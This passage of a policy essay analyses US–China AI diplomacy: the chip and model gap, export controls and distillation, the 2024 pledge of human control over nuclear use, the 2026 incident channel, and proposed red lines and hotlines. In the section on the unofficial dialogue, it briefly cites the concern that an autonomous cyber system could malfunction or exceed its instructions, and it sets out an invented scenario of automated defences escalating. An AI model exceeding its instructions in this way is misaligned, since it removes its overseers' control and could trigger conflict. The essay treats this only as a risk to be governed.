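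The case for crisis communication holds despite the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and those differences may strengthen it. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned in September 2026 that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts urged both countries to prepare, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

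The Chinese objection to a two-power arrangement is partly right. China and the United States have 90 percent of frontier computing, so they could begin a bilateral limit on their own, but it would soon need many more members. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips (an invented figure), other countries would have a million. At the draft treaty's rate, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week, 600 times the amount at which the treaty would ban a training run.

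China refused to join the superpowers' Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years, partly because it considered the terms unequal. If Beijing and Washington wrote the first rules for AI together, other countries could make the same complaint about China.

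## The technology gap, export controls and the fear of a frozen ranking

China and the United States would negotiate AI rules from unequal positions. The United States has the best models and most of the chips, and it restricts which chips China can buy. If both governments agreed to stop where they are, the United States would stay ahead, so China has a reason to refuse if it expects to catch up.

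### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from two months to more than a year, largely because researchers measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many tests into one index. It found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released that April.

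In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the new DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's tests included some that developers could not have prepared for. On one set of mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent and DeepSeek V4 solved 96 percent, but on a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 about 32 percent. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

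Chinese newspapers tend to report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. In April Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 percent between the top US and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. These figures compare test scores at one moment. When most models score near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of work.

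The ranking also changes quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was third in the world by one measure when it came out in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Even in July, it was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

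The gap in chips is much wider. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Comparison | United States | China | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 | 72 percent | About 10 percent | October 2026 |
| Computing power of the chips produced in 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: less than 4 | September 2026 |
| Computing power of one large data center | SpaceX's Colossus 2: 100 | Huawei's Horinger site: 7 | November 2026 |

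Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, about a third of China's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. For comparison, Huawei's whole Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Negotiators would therefore start with a very rough idea of how much computing power China has.

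Huawei may fall further behind. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### What each limit would preserve

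Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, divided as in the first row of the table above. The United States has 72, China has 10 and everyone else has 18.

| Limit | United States (72) | China (10) | US units for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Keeps 72 | Keeps 10 | 7.2 |
| Cut of 50 percent | Gives up 36 | Gives up 5 | 7.2 |
| Growth of 50 percent a year for three years | Rises to 243 | Rises to 34 | 7.2 |
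| Common ceiling of 40 | Gives up 32 | May add 30 | 1, if China builds to the limit |
| Common ceiling of 10 | Gives up 62 | Gives up nothing | 1 |

As with warheads, a freeze or an equal cut would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling would remove it. Computing power grows much faster than nuclear arsenals, so negotiators might limit its growth instead. An equal growth rate would widen the American lead from 62 units to 209 over three years, even though it sounds fair.

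A ceiling is worth much less to a country that cannot buy enough chips to reach it. If China could add five units a year with imported chips, it would reach a ceiling of 40 in six years. If export controls held it to two units a year, reaching it would take 15 years. Beijing would probably want the controls lifted as part of any such deal, since the United States could otherwise keep its lead for years while honoring the treaty.

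The effect of a freeze also depends on what it counts. Suppose a treaty froze the number of chips but let each country replace old ones. If new American chips were four times as fast as the old ones and new Chinese chips only twice as fast, the ratio would double from 7.2 to 14.4 without either side adding a chip.

Chinese negotiators might find a limit on the size of a single training run more attractive. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 7 × 10²⁵. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would have allowed Kimi K2 Thinking but not GPT-5. The United States would still have seven times as much computing power for experiments and serving customers. But China could keep up in model size, and the same rule would apply to both countries, as in the nuclear test ban China signed in 1996.

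### Export controls and the Geneva talks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, but by then Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Its share was 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

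Chinese companies have kept their models competitive partly by renting American chips abroad and partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Washington and the American laboratories are now trying to stop both practices. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for renting Chinese companies large amounts of computing power in overseas data centers.

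Z.AI has already missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American laboratories have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both reports come from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

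Chips had also been a central subject of the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. According to McGuire, American technical experts outlined the dangers they thought the two countries most shared, and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.

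Other American accounts agree that the Chinese raised export controls but differ on how hard they pressed. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Chinese wanted the controls lifted and that the two sides had expected different conversations. People familiar with the talks told The Economist (*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*) that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls.

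The Chinese Foreign Ministry's public summary described a constructive exchange on AI's risks and global governance. It also recorded China's protest against American restrictions and its wish for the United Nations to take the main role. The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Both governments confirm that they aired grievances, but they differ on whether they also had a real discussion of risk. Neither has published a transcript. The harshest version comes from anonymous sources who seem to be on the American side, so it deserves some caution.

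Beijing had a fair reason to bring up chips, because Washington was asking for cooperation on a technology it was trying to keep from China. But some AI dangers would threaten China however many chips it had, and refusing to discuss them would be a dangerous way to protest. American diplomats told The Economist that China has a habit of using talks as leverage. In 2022 China broke off discussions on climate change because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

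An obvious compromise is for the United States to ease its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer says Washington should reject this exchange of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. The United States could give up a lot in such a trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips exported in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The offer may also appeal less to Beijing than in 2024, since the government now steers companies toward Chinese chips even when American ones are for sale.

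### Unequal treaties and second-tier status

The argument over chips touches an older grievance, the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. The Economist says these treaties have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status, and it quotes Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment on Chinese wariness of stronger partners. In the Treaty of Nanjing of 1842, which ended the First Opium War, Britain took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports. Later treaties held Chinese tariffs to about 5 percent and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. China did not recover control of its tariffs until about 1930, so for most of a century it could not protect new industries from foreign competition.

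A treaty that limited Chinese computing power would invite comparison with the old treaties, because it too would let foreigners restrict an industry that China wants to build. Xi Jinping has promised to end China's "century of humiliation", and many Chinese commentators thought the trade deal made during Trump's first term was as lopsided as those treaties. Xi would take a serious political risk by signing an AI agreement that looked similarly lopsided.

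The comparison does not fit the current proposals well, though. Britain imposed its terms after a military victory, while China is free to reject an American proposal. Even the strict draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives Beijing a veto. China has also accepted demanding agreements since then, including the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention. China's history explains why its officials would look hard for unequal terms, but it does not show that every limit is unequal.

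Some Chinese writers go further and say American talk of danger is a pretext for holding China back. In September 2026 the Beijing magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, under the title *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*. The report puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind and describes the military, cyber and biological risks they pose. The magazine's introduction says Americans ultimately use these "security threats" to lobby their government to suppress China. It adds that the United States can use its control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, citing the restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

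American policy gives this charge some support. Washington usually justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, but McGuire also mentions the competition for global markets and warns that a smaller gap would send more of the economic gains to Chinese companies. A policy can serve both safety and commercial advantage. The charge is less convincing when applied to every warning about AI, because Chinese officials issue similar ones. ABC News reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws in computer systems, naming Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples.

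In its official plan for AI, China asks Western countries to share the technology with poor ones, so that the world does not split into haves and have-nots. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made such a split official by recognizing only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

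The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state and did not cap its arsenal, yet China refused to join until 1992. A freeze on computing power would be harder on Beijing because it would keep China permanently below the United States, though far above most other countries. Unlike the treaty, the export controls also offer nothing in return for the technology they deny China.

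Many Americans would not want to copy that part of the bargain. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that technology and training shared under Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program sometimes ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg expect the same of shared AI, which is even harder to keep out of military use because the same model can do both civilian and military work.

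### Whether a wider lead would bring China to the table

McGuire accepts that China will not agree to real limits while it thinks it can catch up, so he concludes that the United States should make catching up look impossible. He estimates that Washington could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the loopholes in its export controls. Beijing would then see American AI as a grave threat and would welcome even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect superior American models to detect cheating.

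This is a coherent account of what a weaker country might want, and Z.AI's delay in November suggests that pressure can slow Chinese companies. It is less clear whether pressure would change Beijing's mind. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei's output will fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's, China should already prefer a freeze at the present ratio to waiting, but it has not asked for one. Chinese leaders may not believe the forecast, or they may prefer being far behind to signing an agreement that gives China a lower rank.

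Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that export controls can widen the gap. It says the gap in models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. It also doubts that there is a point at which a lead becomes decisive, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Two or three months is at the low end of the estimates, and CAISI's was eight. But even eight months is about average for the period since 2023, so the controls had not clearly widened the gap by May 2026, though they may have kept it from closing.

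Another difficulty with McGuire's plan is that the further ahead the United States was, the less reason it would have to limit itself. McGuire himself says that China would have little leverage in the negotiations, so an American president with a two-year lead would have to give up part of it for little in return. China's reply to such a policy is easy to predict, since its Foreign Ministry already condemned "vicious competition" in September. Chinese officials who suspect that safety is a pretext would take maximum pressure as proof that it is.

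Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), draw the opposite conclusion. They think Beijing favors AI arms control as a chance to cheat while Americans obey. They therefore reject a treaty on any terms and recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools and talent for as long as possible, which they estimate to be five to ten years.

If the NIPP paper is right that China would sign binding limits and then cheat, China should be quick to sign agreements that limit its rivals. It does promote global frameworks with few obligations, as the paper points out. But China is also far behind in nuclear weapons, where a government planning to cheat would have had the same incentive to sign, and it has refused American invitations to negotiate since 2019. China would defend its record by citing the chemical weapons inspectors it has received and its halt to nuclear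 tests in 1996, although Washington now disputes that the tests stopped. McGuire also calls China's compliance record poor, but his essay gives no example. He and the NIPP paper cannot both be right, since he thinks China would avoid binding limits altogether.

An American slowdown might also help China catch up less than people fear, because some of China's progress depends on American sources. In a December 2026 post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies develop themselves from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is eight points behind on some scale and gains 12 points a year, five of them from American sources. If American progress stopped, China would catch up in eight months at that pace, but would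 need almost 14 without those five points. An American slowdown would therefore be safer if it came with better protection against copying.

Those who favor talks despite the gap expect less from them. Singer would start by comparing safety tests. He thinks this has become possible since 2024 because Chinese laboratories have begun to test for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the Shanghai AI Lab's results were similar to his own company's. On this reading, talks would produce useful exchanges but no agreed limits, which fits China's record in nuclear diplomacy better than the other two readings do.

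Some American arguments for talking would nevertheless alarm Beijing, because they could reinforce a Chinese official's suspicion that requests for safety data are a way to collect secrets. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that dialogue shows Washington the direction of Chinese AI and its successes and failures. She adds that a country shut out of the conversation could not understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

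### Pressure in the nuclear record

The Cold War offers some support for the idea that pressure leads to agreement, but less than McGuire needs.

| Case | Pressure on the weaker side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly on the bomb | Moscow refused and tested its own in 1949 |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis, which frightened both sides | Agreement within about nine months |
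| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Limited, as Moscow was near parity | Agreement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | New American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 | Moscow walked out, then agreed to abolish such missiles |
| China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Risk of sanctions; American nuclear cooperation withheld | China joined |
| Three-way talks, 2020 | A boast that Washington could outspend its rivals | China refused and kept building |

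The INF Treaty is the best evidence that pressure works. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States, and only after the Americans had deployed theirs. But Washington gave up all of those missiles in return, and Moscow had a new leader who wanted better relations. China also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after American pressure, but Washington had offered a civilian nuclear agreement that Chinese industry wanted. In 1946 and 2020, the United States had a large lead but offered little that the weaker side valued, and it got no agreement.

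McGuire emphasizes the Cuban missile crisis, which he argues gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility that Chinese leaders never acquired. He sensibly does not want to wait for a similar disaster in AI, but a wide American lead probably would not instill the same sense of responsibility. Both governments had reason to fear for their survival in October 1962, whereas under maximum pressure China would feel most of the fear. China's leaders responded to that kind of fear after the American threats of the 1950s by building a nuclear bomb.

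## Hotlines, human control and other limited steps

For AI, China has so far accepted only the parts of the US–Soviet model that do not limit what it builds. By early December 2026, it had endorsed one principle about nuclear weapons, resumed official talks and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It had accepted no limits on chips or models and no inspectors. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the steps agreed in 2026 with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain AI in either country or change the balance between them.

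### The 2024 statement on nuclear use

The oldest of these steps dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in a single sentence, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy," according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

Scholars had reached the same conclusion earlier. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Fu Ying and John Allen first led. In a Brookings (2025) transcript, an American speaker says the participants had already agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and were proud when the presidents endorsed the idea. The scholars had shown that experts from both countries could accept the principle, though the order of events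 doesn't prove that they persuaded anyone.

Beijing gave up little by agreeing. A Chinese launch order already has to come from the Central Military Commission, and China has long preferred promises about the use of nuclear weapons to limits on their number. The principle also applies equally to both countries. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan only four months earlier, so it seems to have treated this question separately.

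MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the statement was not a formal agreement. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and would have done so whatever the other decided, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls human control of nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit", since the decision to use them is probably the last one any leader would hand to a computer.

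The statement leaves out most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear decision. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons from the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. The table shows how the 2024 wording applies to some possible uses of AI.

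| Use of AI | Does the 2024 wording rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A computer orders a nuclear launch | Yes |
| A computer reports an incoming attack and leaders order a launch | No |
| A computer chooses the targets for a strike that leaders have ordered | Probably not |
| A computer attacks the other country's nuclear command network | No |
| A computer directs conventional missiles at nuclear bases | No |

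The second row may matter most. Suppose a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive, sensors and software take five minutes to identify it, and a launch order must go out ten minutes before impact. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If he sees only a computer's summary, he formally makes the decision but may have no way to notice a mistake. This is a growing concern for China, which, according to the Pentagon, is building the ability to launch on warning.

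People also paraphrase the sentence differently. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) says the presidents agreed that nuclear weapons should always be under human control, which could cover much more than the decision to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, describes an agreement on the "authorization or execution" of launches. Neither phrase is in the 2024 text.

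Sun, who works at Tsinghua's CISS, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, partly because AI may have benefits there. He suggests that the two countries divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps, assess the risk at each step and look for red lines that both could accept. He would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle. Extending the principle to them would be easier than working out its details, because those details could reveal how a country's command system works.

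Promises about human control are also hard to verify. Sheena Greitens asks in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* whether they are credible or only tactical, given the difficulty of checking for AI in nuclear command. Washington has always regarded China's no-first-use pledge as too hard to verify, yet it accepted a promise about human control that has the same problem.

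### From the Beijing summit to the September talks

After the Lima meeting, the two governments did little about AI for more than a year. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but according to CNAS the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic shared the model with selected organizations so they could repair their systems. None of these organizations was Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Five weeks later, at their summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

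The two governments described the purpose of their AI dialogue differently from the start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue but gave no agenda, saying only that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance. Before the summit, some Chinese analysts had expected the presidents to discuss channels for military AI risks, as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post.

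Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin. In early September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Skeptics on each side take the other's interest in talking as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, while American skeptics say China wants AI agreements because it is behind.

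The talks took place in New York around September 20, during trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The 2024 talks in Geneva were a diplomatic meeting outside that mechanism.

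Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the clearest written commitments so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' lists of results, which are nearly identical on AI. Both governments promise a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November.

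The Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Another Chinese account of the visit, which Lonergan quotes, says AI "must be kept under human control". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details. It also reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working-level contacts worthwhile.

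### What the two sides said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without explaining them.

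Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the promise in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without involving a human.

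These differ greatly in practice. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but it violates the first because the drones make hundreds of military decisions without anyone's approval. Whether it satisfies the middle version depends on what counts as major.

Voice of America found that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control, a principle that extends far beyond weapons but is less specific about them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is therefore safer to treat the understanding as Bessent's report of a conversation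 than as a Chinese commitment.

| Date | Step | Where it appears | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official account of the Lima meeting | No shared definition |
| May 2026 | Government talks on AI | Statements by both governments | One round, in September |
| September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue, with a session in November | Both governments' lists of results | No public report of a separate November session |
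| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists of results | No published procedures |
| September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication | Chinese list | No public report that it has been signed |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | No published text |

It is unclear whether officials held the session planned for November or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

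### Red lines from the unofficial dialogue

Two weeks before Xi's visit, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published more detailed proposals in papers by two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University. AsiaOne, which carried a Reuters account of the papers, says the group's work helps inform official discussions.

Jiang wants the two countries to agree on explicit red lines. These would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The rule about nuclear use repeats the 2024 statement, but the one about command systems goes beyond it.

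Sisson similarly proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell this from a deliberate attack.

Under either rule, a general could still order a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command. The risk matters more to China than to the United States, because a country with fewer weapons depends more on getting its launch orders through. A ban on all such attacks would suit Beijing better, but no one could verify it, and American planners might not want to give up the option. The narrower rules would at least reduce the chance that a machine starts a nuclear crisis by accident.

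Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise, he warns, both governments could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. For example, one army might require an officer to approve every target, while the other might let an officer supervise 50 drones and intervene only if something looked wrong. In a separate brief, Jiang says that finding a practical definition requires more research on how armies use AI in practice.

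Participants in the dialogue have already struggled to agree on vocabulary. They published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, but *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) says they had still not completed a mutually agreed one by October 2025, and that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control". Officials are unlikely to settle this phrase in one session if experts who have met for years cannot agree on it.

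Neither government has publicly endorsed the papers. In China, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control could take them up. It handles nuclear weapons and missiles and is also formally responsible for AI, although Chinese scholars often reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reports that Washington has no equivalent office and divides responsibility for AI among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon.

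However, the September talks took place in a different part of the bureaucracy, since Bessent and He are economic officials. A trade negotiation brings AI to the attention of powerful people, but either side could also trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chip sales. An agreement on military incidents would need to involve the arms control department and the PLA.

### How two automated defenses could escalate

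Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline because he expects automated cyber exchanges to move too quickly for people to intervene. In his scenario, one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

The table illustrates this scenario with invented details. Criminals rent an American server and use it to probe a Chinese military network. Each country's defenses respond within two seconds, and each response disables twice as many computers as the one before.

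| Time | Event | Computers disabled by the latest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | China's system disables the American server | 1 |
| 2 seconds | The American system treats this as an attack and strikes back | 2 |
| 20 seconds | The exchange spreads to other networks | 1,024 |
| 40 seconds | It reaches power grids and banks | About 1 million |
| 5 minutes | Officers on both sides start to work out what happened | |

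A real exchange would probably slow down as each system ran out of weaknesses to exploit, but a telephone call that takes five minutes to connect could not stop it. The call could still affect what people decide next. An American commander who sees that networks are down and power stations are failing may conclude that China has begun a war and order a missile strike. A Chinese officer could tell him that the operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that China was still investigating.

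The American may doubt this, since a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same. Suppose he thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If an innocent government would always claim an accident and an attacker would do so 80 percent of the time, the claim lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the caller also shuts down the system and shares its records, which an innocent government would always do but an attacker would do only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

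A hotline would therefore work best if both sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to provide. Beijing would be reluctant to hand over records from a military computer system, for the same reasons that it keeps inspectors away from its missiles, but switching the system off would reveal less.

The two countries could also prevent the exchange by limiting automated defenses to acting inside their own networks. China's system would then block the criminals without disabling the American server, and the American system would have nothing to respond to. This limit would be stricter than either paper's rules, which protect only the most important systems.

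### Why Chinese officers might not answer

The most serious objection to a hotline is that China may not answer. The two militaries already have a crisis line, but in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose *War on the Rocks* article AsiaOne quotes, attributes this to China's top-down decision-making. Officers have no authority to take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to speak until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and government and chosen a response, which "may take days if not longer".

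The balloon crossed the United States over several days, so China had far more time to respond than it would in a cyber exchange. An unanswered call can also do harm, because American officers who know that a hotline exists may interpret silence as hostility when the person at the other end is only waiting for instructions.

China communicates better when its leaders have decided in advance what to say, as when it notified Washington before testing a long-range missile in September 2024. An AI hotline may therefore work better if as much as possible is settled beforehand. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun suggests naming the responsible departments and specifying which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese officer who also works at CISS, wants clear conditions for when the two sides must make contact. Such rules would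 let an officer answer the phone without taking a risk, because the officer would be following orders.

Washington and Moscow included such obligations in the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Their hotline connected the two leaderships directly, which suited the highly centralized Soviet system. Freeman's account suggests that a line to Xi's staff might be more useful than the military one Jiang proposes, though leaders may still want time to consult. The September documents do not specify who would answer the new AI channel.

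### Rules for ships and the argument about staying away

Another Chinese objection to crisis rules comes from encounters at sea. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou describes more than two decades of military talks in which the Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters. The Chinese replied that such encounters in Chinese waters should stop. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese answered, "You are safest when you stay away."

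Beijing worries that safety rules would make it easier for American forces to operate close to China. The rules would make each patrol less risky, so Washington would have less reason to cut back on them. The United States regards these patrols as lawful and does not think it should have to stop them to avoid a collision. Zhou says Washington and Moscow had an easier time because each had a clearly defined sphere of influence and they could avoid direct confrontation.

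China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement despite the objection. Zhou himself wants China and the United States to learn from the professional contacts of the Cold War and extend that approach to cyber, space and AI.

Some AI incidents would raise the same dispute. CNAS asks what would happen if an American and a Chinese autonomous drone ship collided. If they collided near the Chinese coast, Beijing would presumably ask why the American ship was there. Rules for drones might encourage more patrols, because a government may be willing to send more ships when no sailors are at risk.

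The argument is weaker for cyberspace, where no one can keep a safe distance. China can still complain about American intrusions, as it did in October 2025 when it accused the United States of hacking its national time center. If China notified Washington of every clash in its own networks, it might seem to accept that American hackers will be there. But an AI system can cross a border by mistake, and then the two countries need to talk even if neither approves of what the other was doing. Beijing could accept a channel for such accidents without accepting American patrols or espionage.

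### The crisis that China never had

A common American explanation for China's reluctance, offered by McGuire among others, is that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis.

The explanation has some merit. Chinese leaders watched the Cuban missile crisis from outside and then denounced the 1963 test ban. They have also never had to negotiate with Washington while both countries prepared for nuclear war. If they expect to control every crisis, they may not see why they need a hotline.

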